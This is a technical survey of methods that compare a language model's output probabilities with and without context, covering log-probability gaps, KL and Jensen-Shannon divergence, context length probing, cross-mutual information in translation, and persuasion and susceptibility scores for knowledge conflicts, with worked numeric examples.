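# Comparing a language model's output probabilities with and without context: methods and limits

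## What is compared and how the difference is measured

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. To write an answer, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

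Any text that precedes a token can change the model's prediction of it. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of a passage, an instruction or a set of examples by running the model twice on the same question, once with that text (the context) and once without it (the context-free run), and comparing the probabilities. They use the comparison to judge whether a model relied on a document, which of several passages mattered, whether a sentence in a summary lacks support in its source, and whether a test set was in the training data. The comparison directly measures only a change in probabilities, which is not enough by itself to answer any of these questions.

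Most of what follows uses a small example with illustrative numbers. The question is "What is the capital of France?", and every possible answer is a single token. Without context, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.90, Lyon 0.05 and all other answers together 0.05. With a false passage that names Lyon as the capital, these probabilities are 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. With a true passage that names Paris, they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

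### Scoring a text that already exists

Real answers run to many tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole answer is that of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on up to the marker that ends the text. Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageable, so papers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

ln p(y | q) = Σₜ ln p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

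Here q is the question, y is the answer and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. Log probabilities are in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the log probabilities of two texts differ by one nat, one text is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

A model can score an answer without writing it. In fixed-text scoring, also known as teacher forcing, a researcher places a finished answer after the question and records the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. One pass over the text is enough. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They worked with RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators had marked the passages that the supplied documents contradict or do not support. The collection did not include probabilities, and the annotations would not have matched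 newly generated answers, so they fed each original answer back to the model that had produced it.

The scorer, the model whose probabilities are measured, can also be a different model from the writer. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) scored fixed answers with the full context, with no context, and with one chunk of the context removed at a time. None of the six scorers had written the answers. Using a separate scorer makes it possible to check the output of a system that returns only text, but the result describes how much the scorer depends on the context, and Bouke acknowledges that the writer may have used the context quite differently.

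### Levels of access, and their confusing names

The model owner's access rules determine which of these runs an outsider can carry out. Text-only access provides the generated text. Probability access adds the output probabilities but does not expose the model's internals. White-box access provides the weights, the activations (intermediate values computed before the output) and the gradients (how the output would respond to small changes in the weights or inputs).

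Papers disagree on whether access to token probabilities counts as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, call it black-box because their method reads token probabilities but nothing inside the model. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses "grey-box" for methods that need token probabilities and "black-box" for those that see only text. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, and Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, make the same distinction. Agnimo and colleagues classify token probabilities as white-box, as does *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access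 To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put log-probabilities in a grey-box category that also includes hidden activations, which most of the others would call white-box. A method with "black-box" in its title may therefore not work on the many commercial chat services that return no probabilities.

### The log-probability gap

The most direct measure takes one text and subtracts its log-probability without the context from its log-probability with it:

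gap(y) = ln p(y | q, c) − ln p(y | q)

where c is the context. Under the false passage the gap for Lyon is ln(0.65/0.05) = ln 13, or +2.56 nats: the passage made Lyon thirteen times as probable. For Paris it is ln(0.30/0.90), or −1.10, a fall to a third.

Statisticians know this quantity as pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. Conditioned on the question, the definition is

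PMI(y; c | q) = ln [ p(y, c | q) / ( p(y | q) · p(c | q) ) ]

The chain rule splits the numerator into p(y | q, c) · p(c | q). The factor p(c | q) also appears in the denominator, so it cancels and leaves the gap. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this derivation for single tokens.

The identity is exact for one coherent probability distribution. Two runs of a language model only approximate it, because the context-free probability need not equal the average over all possible contexts. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), which works with machine translation, calls its version pointwise cross-mutual information (P-CXMI) and notes that its value depends on what the models have learned. A positive value in that paper means that the context helped, but Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) print the same measure with the ratio inverted in *Quantifying the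 Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, so a helpful context gives a negative value under their formula.

The gap reflects only the change in probability of the text being scored. The log probability of "Paris" falls by 1.10 nats whether the lost probability goes to "Lyon", to "Marseille" or to a hundred other continuations. Cífka and Liutkus preferred a measure over the whole distribution for their own purposes because the token that comes next may be one of many plausible continuations. They acknowledge that a score tied to the generated token might be reasonable for studying text that a model itself generated.

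The gap also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on how large they are. A word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a gap of 2.30, not far below Lyon's, but the model will still almost never write it. The plain difference in probability, which Sarti and colleagues mention as another option, distinguishes the two cases (0.60 for Lyon, 0.0009 for the rare word). However, it is tiny for changes among improbable words, including changes a researcher may care about.

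The gap also has an upper limit. With the true passage, the gap for Paris is only ln(0.98/0.90), or +0.09. Even a passage that made Paris certain would raise it only to ln(1/0.90), or +0.11. Any positive gap is therefore small when the model's parametric knowledge, learned in training, already gives the answer a high probability.

### KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions, P and Q, over the vocabulary:

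KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

If P is the distribution with the context and Q is the one without it, each logarithm in the KL sum is one token's gap. KL is therefore the average gap, weighted by each token's probability with the context. For the false passage, KL is 0.30 × (−1.10) + 0.65 × 2.56 + 0.05 × 0, or 1.34 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

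KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so a results table that doesn't state the order is ambiguous. KL(without ‖ with) weights the tokens by their probabilities without context, so the drop in the probability of "Paris" contributes most to the total, which is 0.90 × 1.10 + 0.05 × (−2.56) ≈ 0.86. Cífka and Liutkus use the prediction with the most context as the reference and interpret the result as the information lost when the model has less context.

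For a single next token, the sum has one term for each token in the vocabulary and can be computed exactly. For whole answers, it would need a term for every possible string, and there are infinitely many. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the usual workaround of sampling texts from the first distribution and averaging their log-ratios. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can even be negative. In the example, a single sample of "Paris" would give an estimate of −1.10, while the true value is 1.34. They propose sampling only the preceding text and computing the KL exactly at each next token, which never increases the variance.

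KL has no upper limit, and rare tokens can inflate it. Suppose the context-free run had given Lyon 0.0005 instead of 0.05, and the difference had gone to Paris. The model would still have answered Paris nearly every time, but KL(with ‖ without) would rise from 1.34 to 4.31.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) tames this by comparing each distribution with their midpoint M instead of with the other:

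JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The JSD is the same in both directions and can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Bouke explains this limit by imagining a fair coin toss that chooses one of the two distributions, from which a token is then drawn. The JSD is how much the token reveals about the toss, which cannot be more than the one bit the toss contains. For the false passage, the midpoint is 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the JSD is 0.23, a third of the maximum. With the rarer Lyon, it rises only to 0.31.

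| Measure (nats) | False passage | True passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for Paris | −1.10 | +0.09 |
| Gap for Lyon | +2.56 | −1.61 |
| KL(with ‖ without) | 1.34 | 0.05 |
| KL(without ‖ with) | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| JSD | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The divergences don't show whether the context made the answer better or worse. Suppose a second model starts out wrong, with 0.90 on Lyon and 0.05 on Paris, and a true passage moves it to 0.30 on Lyon and 0.65 on Paris. Both KL values and the JSD are the same as in the middle column of the table, where the passage made a correct answer wrong.

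A divergence also does not show which tokens' probabilities changed. An answer can begin with "Paris" or with "The" (as in "The capital is Paris"), so a passage that changes only the phrasing can produce a large divergence. Goldshtein and colleagues describe a similar problem with detectors of false answers that use probability values without the words attached to them. Such a detector cannot distinguish a model split between "big" and "small" from one split between "big" and "huge". Adding the identity of the candidate tokens raised their detector's average AUC across three open models and three question sets from 72.1% to 79.1%. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. Their experiment did not compare runs with and without context, but it suggests that keeping only a summary number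 discards useful information.

### Change, use and support

The true passage states the answer outright, yet the KL divergence is only 0.05. A small divergence does not mean that the passage is irrelevant to the answer, because a change in the output, the model's use of the passage, and the passage's support for the answer are different things.

The formulas measure how much the output probabilities change, which may not reflect whether the model used the passage to reach its answer. With the true passage, the model may have copied "Paris" from the text or recalled it from training. Both would give similar probabilities, so the small divergence does not show which happened. If two passages both name Lyon, removing either one alone (leave-one-out ablation) may leave Lyon's probability at 0.65, making each passage look as if it had no effect. Removing a passage also shortens the input, shifts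 the position of later tokens and sometimes breaks the formatting, and Bouke lists all three as reasons why a score can change when the passage's content played no part.

Whether a source supports a statement depends only on the two texts, not on the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if its content backs the statement, whichever model produced it, and contributive if it led the model to produce the statement. That paper reserved "contributive" for training data. *ContextCite* (2024) extends the term to passages in the context and points to the clearest case where the two kinds differ, which is when a model misreads its source. Suppose the passage had said only that Lyon was once the chief city of Roman Gaul, and the model had still shifted to Lyon. The gap would still be +2.56 because the passage caused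 the answer, even though it does not support it.

These comparisons do not measure whether an answer is true. A model that answers "Lyon" because the false passage supports it is faithful to its source but wrong about France. *RAG-Stress* (2026) deliberately creates this situation by editing one assertion in a retrieved text so that it supports a chosen wrong answer, then counts how often models abandon an answer that they had got right without retrieval. Models did so more often when instructed to put the documents first than when allowed to draw on prior knowledge. Conversely, under the RAGTruth criterion that Agnimo and colleagues use, a correct statement counts as a hallucination if the supplied documents do not support it.

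### What every study has to settle

Researchers remove the context in several ways. Bouke leaves it empty. Cífka and Liutkus cut it off from the left, so that the model sees less and less of the preceding text. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) replaces the question and everything around it with only the word "Answer:" to measure how probable each candidate answer is in general, then subtracts that. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) masks words, which preserves the length of the sentence but only suits models trained to fill in masks.

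The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no context, about six points more than with the retrieved passages. When three true but off-topic passages replaced those, it declined to answer any of the 147 questions, following an instruction to answer only from the context. That instruction makes no sense without context, so the context-free run used a different one. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the wording of the instruction, as the paper acknowledges. Later experiments in language modelling and translation test the replacement text more systematically.

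A study can hold the answer fixed or let the model write a new one in each run. New answers are what a user would see, and they suit studies of whether a passage changes the final answer. But they differ in wording and length, so they can't be compared token by token, and sampling adds noise. Sarti and colleagues fix the answer for that reason. In one of their examples, a model translates into French a question about whether "they" are at the hotel. With the preceding sentences it writes the feminine "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?", and without them it writes "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?". The researchers then run the model on the first version without the preceding sentences and compare the probability distributions with and without context at each token.

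Because the answer is fixed, the context-free run scores a sentence that it would not have generated, and it may give that sentence a low probability merely because it would have worded the same thing differently. A fixed answer also reveals information about the missing context. For example, in another of the French translations, the feminine "elles" comes before "retournées" and "entourées". After "elles", grammar requires the feminine endings whether or not the model has seen the context, so most of the gap should appear at the pronoun and little at the words that agree with it.

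The way a study pools its token scores therefore matters. Suppose that in a ten-token answer, the gap between the scores with and without the passage is 2.56 for "Lyon" and zero for the other nine tokens. The sum and the maximum are both 2.56, but the mean is 0.26. A sum also treats long answers differently from short ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* notes that the joint probability of a text penalises a longer wording against a shorter one with the same meaning, and describes the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the exponential of the mean log-probability) as one alternative. A mean corrects for length but dilutes the change in the one word that matters. Conventions can differ even within one paper. *Dual-objective Language Models* divides the log-probability by the number of characters on five benchmarks, subtracts the "Answer:" score on three others, and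 leaves the log-probability unchanged on one more.

Experiments show this kind of dilution. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) finds that a suitable context clearly raises the probability of an otherwise odd target word, but raises the score of the sentence around it much less reliably. Bouke measured the effect of dilution on detecting unsupported sentences in RAGTruth answers. Scoring every sentence by the mean gap of its whole answer gave an AUC of 0.690. Averaging within each sentence instead, using the same two runs of the scorer, raised it to 0.745. For deciding whether an answer contained any unsupported sentence, the lowest sentence gap did better than the average over the answer (0.814 against 0.736).

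## Use of earlier text in language modelling and translation

In running text, a word's context is the text before it, so researchers can vary how much of that text a model receives and record how the prediction changes. In language modelling, they usually shorten the preceding text by a few tokens at a time, while in machine translation they add or remove whole neighbouring sentences.

### Context length probing

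The method of Cífka and Liutkus, context length probing, has four steps:

1. Pick a target token in a document and run the model on only the one token before it, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to a maximum length.
2. Take the next-token distribution from the longest context as the reference.
3. For each shorter length c, compute D(c) = KL(P_longest ‖ P_c), the divergence between the reference and the prediction from c tokens.
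4. Score each earlier token by how far D drops when that token enters the window.

One of their examples comes from a Harry Potter novel. An owl swoops through a dining-room window, and a few lines later a man explains that his wife is "mortally afraid of birds". With "birds" as the target, D mostly changes gradually as the context window grows, but drops sharply when the window reaches "owl" and "swoop".

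The score measures what a token adds to the text that follows it, not how informative the token is by itself. If two passages name Lyon, as in the earlier example, the window reaches the nearer one first, so that passage gets nearly all of the drop and the farther one almost none. A token's score is negative if adding it moves the prediction away from the reference. The scores for one target add up to D(1), because the intermediate values cancel and D is zero at the longest context.

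Scoring every token at every context length takes N runs for a document of N tokens. In one run over a segment, the model predicts the second token from one token of context, the third from two, and so on. Sliding the segment through the document one token at a time covers every combination of token and context length. The computation still took 318 days of processor-core time for three small models and eight documents, including debugging and discarded runs. Moving the segment k tokens at a time divides the number of runs by k, but the scores then apply to blocks of k tokens.

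The procedure also assumes that a model can handle text that starts mid-sentence. Cífka and Liutkus argue that large models can, because developers usually join their training documents together and cut the result into fixed-length chunks, regardless of where sentences begin. A model trained on differently prepared data might need further training first.

One study tested two versions of GPT-2 (117 million and 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6.1 billion) with up to 1,023 tokens of context. The eight English documents, totalling 20,672 tokens, included fiction, an online manual and European Parliament proceedings. Most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's average loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) levelled off at 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from a short context,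 but predictions kept improving as the window grew, and at 162 tokens proper nouns became easier to predict than common nouns. Names in the context also had the highest average importance scores, which makes sense because a name is hard to guess until it has appeared once. The exact lengths are only a rough guide because the documents were few and all in one language.

The shortest context window is one token, because a model of this kind needs some input before it can output a distribution. "No context" in plain language modelling therefore always means some minimal context that the researcher has chosen. The scores leave out whatever the nearest token contributes, because that token is present even in the shortest window. A researcher could instead supply only the marker that separates documents in the training data, but the model would then predict how a new document begins, which is a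 different task from predicting a word in mid-sentence.

### The shortest context that is enough

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. They defined the minimal context length as the smallest number of immediately preceding tokens from which the model ranks the actual next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up. They ran three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on news, Wikipedia articles, stories, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. From each collection, they sampled 100 positions in each of 100 documents. At each position, they started with the last 32 tokens and lengthened the window in steps.

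In 75–80% of cases, the last 32 to 96 tokens were enough to predict the next one, even when the full text ran to 7,000 tokens. The pattern also held for Wikipedia articles in eight languages and for computer code. But the researchers kept only the positions where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently, so the percentage applies only to those predictions, which may be easier than average.

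The criterion is also met as soon as the right word has a clear lead, even if more context would still change the probabilities. A second version instead finds the shortest context whose whole next-token distribution lies within a set distance of the full-context one, and it does not need the actual next token. The distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence defined earlier, so the two thresholds the researchers tried, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to divergences of 0.01 and 0.04. In the earlier example, the true passage about Paris moves the distribution by 0.12, so it would count as necessary at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.2.

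Short contexts are sufficient much less often by this measure. For Llama 3, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75% of positions in the government reports under the next-token criterion, but for only 36% under the distance criterion. With the last 64 tokens, the figures were 81% and 45% for news, and 78% and 32% for Wikipedia. The threshold used in this comparison is not stated. At the stricter threshold, the results partly split into two groups, with some predictions needing only a short context and others nearly all of the text. Most of the second group came from the shorter sequences. So a few dozen words are usually enough for the model to predict the next word, if it can do so at all, but earlier text often still affects how probable the alternatives are.

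The distance can also be used to detect words that depend on distant text. Vakilian and colleagues compared predictions from the last 32 tokens and from the full context, and classed a position as long-context if the distance between them exceeded 0.6. To test this where the answer was known, they inserted a sentence containing a random six-digit number into a document and, at the end, asked for the number. The distances were larger when the sentence was far back than when it was within the last 32 tokens. On ordinary text, the detector found 80–90% of the positions that an existing test labelled long-context. This is weaker evidence than the six-digit test, because the existing test relies mainly on the log-probability gap between the same two predictions.

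### Cross-mutual information in translation

Translation largely avoids the problem of an empty context window, because the source sentence stays in the input when the researcher removes the sentences around it.

Those sentences sometimes decide the translation. In one example from Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, the English text is "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb." German needs "sie" for "it", because "Kirche" is feminine, but nothing in the second sentence shows that. A model may be able to take in the first sentence and still make no use of it, so the researchers proposed a measure of actual use, conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI):

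CXMI = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

X is the source sentence, Y its human translation and C the context. H is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the human translations in a test set. Written out for N sentences, the measure is the log-probability gap averaged over the test set:

CXMI ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ln [ q(yᵢ | xᵢ, Cᵢ) / q(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Unlike true mutual information, CXMI can be negative, because q is a trained model that may handle the extra text badly. True mutual information assumes an ideal predictor, which extra information cannot make worse on average.

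The formula allows a different model for each term, such as a sentence-level system and a document-level system. But two systems would also differ in architecture, training or random starting values, and any of these could change the probabilities, so Fernandes and colleagues used one model for both terms. During training they randomly varied the number of context sentences from zero to four, so that the model could translate with or without context. Without such training, the context-free run would give the model an unfamiliar kind of input, and part of the gap between the probabilities would come from that unfamiliarity.

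The translation models were trained on about 200,000 sentences of TED talks, from English into German and French. The first context sentence raised CXMI the most. Further sentences added less and less, and for models trained only on the talks, a longer English context lowered CXMI. Earlier sentences in the target language raised CXMI slightly more than earlier English ones. Models first trained on 82 to 104 million other sentence pairs used the target-language context better but barely used the English context.

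To check that CXMI reflects useful context, the researchers used test sets of paired translations, one correct and one with an error that only the context reveals, such as the wrong pronoun. For each item, they recorded whether the model preferred the correct version with context but not without it. The correlation between this result and the item's CXMI was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. The correlations are modest, although CXMI should also reflect uses of context that the test sets do not cover.

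The researchers also hid random words of the current source sentence during training, to make the model rely more on its context. CXMI then rose at every context size, although nothing was hidden at test time. In models trained only on the talks and given one context sentence in each language, accuracy on German pronouns also rose, from 61% to 66%. It hardly changed in the models with more training.

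Honda, Fernandes and Zerva (2023), in *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues*, measured both CXMI and translation quality. They adapted mBART, a multilingual translation model, to 20,000 sentences of business dialogue. BLEU measures the overlap between a model's output and a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Context sentences | CXMI, English context | BLEU | CXMI, Japanese context | BLEU |
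|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.04 | 0 | 26.04 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 25.87 | 0.65 | 25.85 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 25.41 | 0.76 | 26.08 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 26.09 | 0.83 | 25.77 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 26.09 | 0.88 | 24.96 |

CXMI rises by smaller and smaller amounts, while BLEU barely changes with English context and ends more than a point lower with Japanese context. CXMI scores a fixed human translation and BLEU scores the model's own output, so context can make the human wording more probable without making the model produce it. If the CXMI values are in nats per sentence, as the formula implies, a value of 0.88 means that context makes the human translation about 2.4 times as probable, which is a small change per word when spread over a whole sentence.

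The gain from each added sentence does not always shrink, either. On a second set of dialogues, from recorded meetings, CXMI rose from 0.07 with one sentence of Japanese context to 0.17 with two, 0.25 with three and 0.48 with four, so the fourth sentence added the most.

### Which words need context

CXMI averages over a test set in which most words need no context. *When Does Translation Require Context?* uses the pointwise version, P-CXMI, to find the words that do. P-CXMI is the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives a human-translated sentence, or a single word in it, with and without context.

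The researchers trained a small model for each of 14 target languages on English TED talks and their translations, with up to three earlier target sentences as context. They then examined the words with the highest P-CXMI, looking at averages by part of speech, averages by word and finally single occurrences. Five kinds of words that need context emerged:

- **Pronouns.** Portuguese uses the feminine "elas" for tools, because "ferramentas" is feminine.
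- **Formality.** "Your daughter?" needs a formal or an informal "your" in French, and Japanese marks politeness with special words and endings.
- **Consistent wording.** A name that a translator has already written one way in Chinese should keep the same characters.
- **Verb forms.** English has one past-tense form where Spanish has several, and the surrounding story decides between them.
- **Omitted words.** "I don't" can stand for "I don't know" in English, but Turkish has to supply the verb.

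Earlier test sets had mostly covered phenomena that linguists already expected to matter. The researchers found the verb forms through their measurements and believed that earlier work had not addressed them.

They then wrote rules to label such words automatically, without using P-CXMI. The labelled words had higher P-CXMI on average than other words, which they took as evidence that models rely on context for them. This check is partly circular, because they had chosen the five categories by reading words with high P-CXMI. A more independent check came from native speakers of eight languages, who found at least 88% of the labels correct in every category except omitted words, where the figure ranged from 26% to 78%.

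A high P-CXMI did not guarantee a better translation. In the smaller models, context often improved the output on omitted words and formality, but not on consistent wording or verb forms.

Honda and colleagues applied the pointwise measure to Japanese honorifics, the words and endings that express respect or humility. The average gap per honorific was small, between 0.05 and 0.07, but one form benefited more than the others. It belongs to "ukagau", a humble verb for visiting someone that speakers use when addressing a superior. In a sentence where a Mr or Ms Takada announces a visit, the model without context produced a phrase meaning "I am Takada". With two earlier sentences it chose the humble verb correctly. (Sarti and colleagues' comparison of several such word-level measures comes later, with the gradient methods they used.)

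### No context, or the wrong context

All of these comparisons remove text, so the side effects of a shorter input, mentioned earlier, could account for part of the change. In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) added a third run that replaced the context with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, at about the same length. They wanted to test whether context helps through its content or only acts as regularisation, noise that can improve a model whatever the text contains.

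The researchers trained three translation models on TED talks. The first took the context and the current sentence as a single joined input. The second processed them in separate encoders, the parts of the network that process input text. The third was trained only on single sentences but was then given context as well. The correct context was the five preceding source sentences and the model's own translations of them. The table gives each model's CXMI relative to its run without context.

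| Model | German, random | German, correct | French, random | French, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined input | −0.320 | +0.014 | −0.320 | +0.006 |
| Separate encoders | −0.002 | −0.002 | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| Single-sentence training | −2.980 | −2.100 | −2.950 | −1.840 |

For the model with separate encoders, the content of the context made no measurable difference in French. The context gave a value of +0.002, which would usually be interpreted as a small benefit, but random tokens gave the same benefit. Accuracy on a French pronoun test is consistent with this, at 76% without context and 75% with it.

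The third model has the opposite problem. Its CXMI in German was −2.10 with the correct context, but random tokens did even more damage, which suggests that the main trouble was the unfamiliar long input rather than misleading content. With the correct context, BLEU fell from 23.2 to 3.5, while accuracy on the German pronoun test rose from 42% to 47%. The model therefore still drew something useful from the context, which a comparison with an empty context alone would have missed.

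The context-free term cancels when one CXMI value is subtracted from another, so the ordinary measure splits into two parts, with R for the random text:

ln [ q(y|x,C) / q(y|x) ] = ln [ q(y|x,C) / q(y|x,R) ] + ln [ q(y|x,R) / q(y|x) ]

The first term on the right compares correct with random context in inputs of similar length. The second is the effect of adding random text rather than none. For the joined-input model in German, the values are +0.014 = 0.334 − 0.320, so the same context appears about 24 times as influential when compared with random tokens as when compared with an empty input.

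A random replacement keeps the length of the input, the approximate position of later tokens and the format, including the separator between context and sentence, so it rules out explanations that an empty context leaves open. But a string of random vocabulary tokens is unlike anything a person would write, and it can itself make translations worse. That effect accounts for nearly all of the larger figure, 0.334. BLEU for the joined-input model was 23.4 without context, 23.3 with the correct context and 20.2 with random tokens. These scores show that the model responds to its context, but not that the correct context improves its translations overall.

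The joined-input model's accuracy on pronouns that depend on context rose from 45% to 58% in German and from 76% to 85% in French. Such pronouns made up only 0.4% of the words in the German TED test set, so the gain almost disappears in an average over all sentences.

An empty context is the better baseline for deciding whether to supply the extra text, since the practical alternative is to leave it out. Random text is better for testing whether the content matters. Running both takes one more pass and separates the effect of the content from the effect of adding any text at all. Real sentences from another document would harm the predictions less than random tokens, and a later section describes experiments that borrow text from other samples in this way.

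Context length probing has no such control. Each shorter window is also a shorter input, and Cífka and Liutkus argue from the way models are trained that this does no harm. Vakilian and colleagues partly controlled for this by leaving the full text in the input and blocking the model's access to the earlier tokens. Every remaining token keeps its original position, but the model still has less text to use.

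Mohammed and Niculae compared only the sign of CXMI between models, not its size. The model with separate encoders has a different number of parameters, which affects the probabilities it learns. More generally, each model's CXMI is measured against its own run without context. Suppose context raises the probability of the right pronoun from 0.30 to 0.60 in one model and from 0.80 to 0.95 in another. The gaps in log probability are 0.69 and 0.17, so the first model appears to use context far more, although the second gives the right pronoun a higher probability both with and without context.

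The same objection applies to some earlier findings. Fernandes and colleagues measured the effects of English and target-language context with two separately trained models, so the slight advantage of target-language context could partly reflect a difference between the models. Their finding that the first context sentence matters most is less open to this objection, because it comes from comparing context sizes within a single model.

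## Passages that conflict with what the model learned in training

A passage can contradict what a model learned in training, for example when a news article reports an event that happened after the developers collected the training data. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. It differs from the translation examples, where the context mostly filled in something the current sentence left open, such as the gender of a pronoun. Researchers compare the model's output probabilities with and without the passage to find out how much the passage changes an answer and which questions have answers that change most easily. Some also use the comparison to change the answer while the model is generating it.

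The simplest measure is the memorisation ratio, the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer after reading a contradicting passage. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) points out that this ratio misses large changes. A passage can cut the probability of an answer from 95% to 51%, but the ratio does not reflect the drop because the top answer stays the same. If all the lost probability goes to one rival answer, the KL divergence is 0.80 nats.

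### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use the whole answer distribution. The persuasion score belongs to a passage c, paired with a question q:

persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

This is the KL divergence between the answers with the passage and a reference distribution p(a | q). The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and is the average persuasion score over many passages:

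susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) · persuasion(c, q) = I(C; A | q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between passage and answer, which measures how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average, when the question is fixed.

The reference p(a | q) is the model's average answer over all the passages, Σ_c p(c) · p(a | c, q), rather than its answer without context. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely passages, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.1 with the second. The average is 0.5, and each passage has a persuasion score of 0.37 nats. If the model's probability of "yes" without context is 0.9, measuring against that instead gives 0 for the first passage and 1.76 nats for the second. A passage that leaves the model's original answer unchanged can therefore have a positive persuasion score.

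The average divergence from the context-free answer always equals the susceptibility plus the divergence of the average answer from the context-free one. In this example, 0.88 = 0.37 + 0.51. Susceptibility leaves out any shift common to all the passages. If every passage moved the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.1, the susceptibility would be zero, even though the model had reversed its answer every time. With two equally likely passages, susceptibility is the JSD between their two answer distributions.

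The score also depends on which passages the researcher samples, since irrelevant sentences usually change the answer less than contradictory claims do. Du and colleagues sampled 600 passages per question, according to Liu and colleagues, and used the next-token distribution instead of the distribution over complete answers.

Neither score shows which answer a passage favours. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) address this in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a passage moves the model's original answers towards a chosen target, such as "Tagalog" for the official language of Austria. They build it on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability between answers that turns one distribution into another, with each amount moved multiplied by the distance between the answers.

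### Familiar and unfamiliar entities

Du and colleagues expected models to rely more on what they learned in training when asked about people and places that appear often in the training data. They found that their scores were related to the model's expected familiarity with an entity. As Liu and colleagues describe the result, when the passages might be relevant, susceptibility is lower for more familiar entities, meaning that passages sway answers about them less. This makes sense for an invented person, because a model has learned nothing about them and can only guess or follow the passage.

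Sampling hundreds of passages for every question is slow, so Liu and colleagues developed an estimate, Fisher susceptibility, that needs no passages at all. They treat a passage as a small change δ to the numerical representation of the question. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately ½ δᵀJδ, where J is the Fisher information matrix, built from the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities. If the changes average to zero and vary equally and independently in every direction, only the sum of the matrix's diagonal matters:

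Fisher susceptibility(q) = Σₐ p(a | q) · ‖∇ ln p(a | q)‖²

The score is high when small changes to the input would strongly affect the probable answers. To save time, the researchers compute it for only the most probable tokens. Computing the score was 70 times faster than sampling 256 passages, but it requires gradients and therefore white-box access.

Adding a whole passage is not a small change, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about directions has no theoretical motivation. Their approximation also starts from the question without context, while the original score uses the average answer over passages. The estimate therefore has to be tested empirically.

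They tested it on 14 models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The 48,800 questions covered 122 relations, such as birthplace or capital. Half the entities were real, and GPT-4 invented the names of the other half. Only about 3% of the sampled passages mentioned the entity in the question. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations between the estimate and sampling among the models.

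| Questions | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Open ("What is the capital of …?") | 0.27–0.66 | 0.37–0.78 |
| Yes-or-no | 0.20–0.40 | 0.18–0.47 |
| Both together | 0.43–0.70 | 0.56–0.77 |

The correlation that Liu and colleagues call strong is weak for yes-or-no questions. For GPT-2 Large, the rank correlation is 0.37 on open questions and 0.32 on yes-or-no questions, but 0.64 on the combined set. The combined figure is higher partly because both measures can separate open questions from yes-or-no ones.

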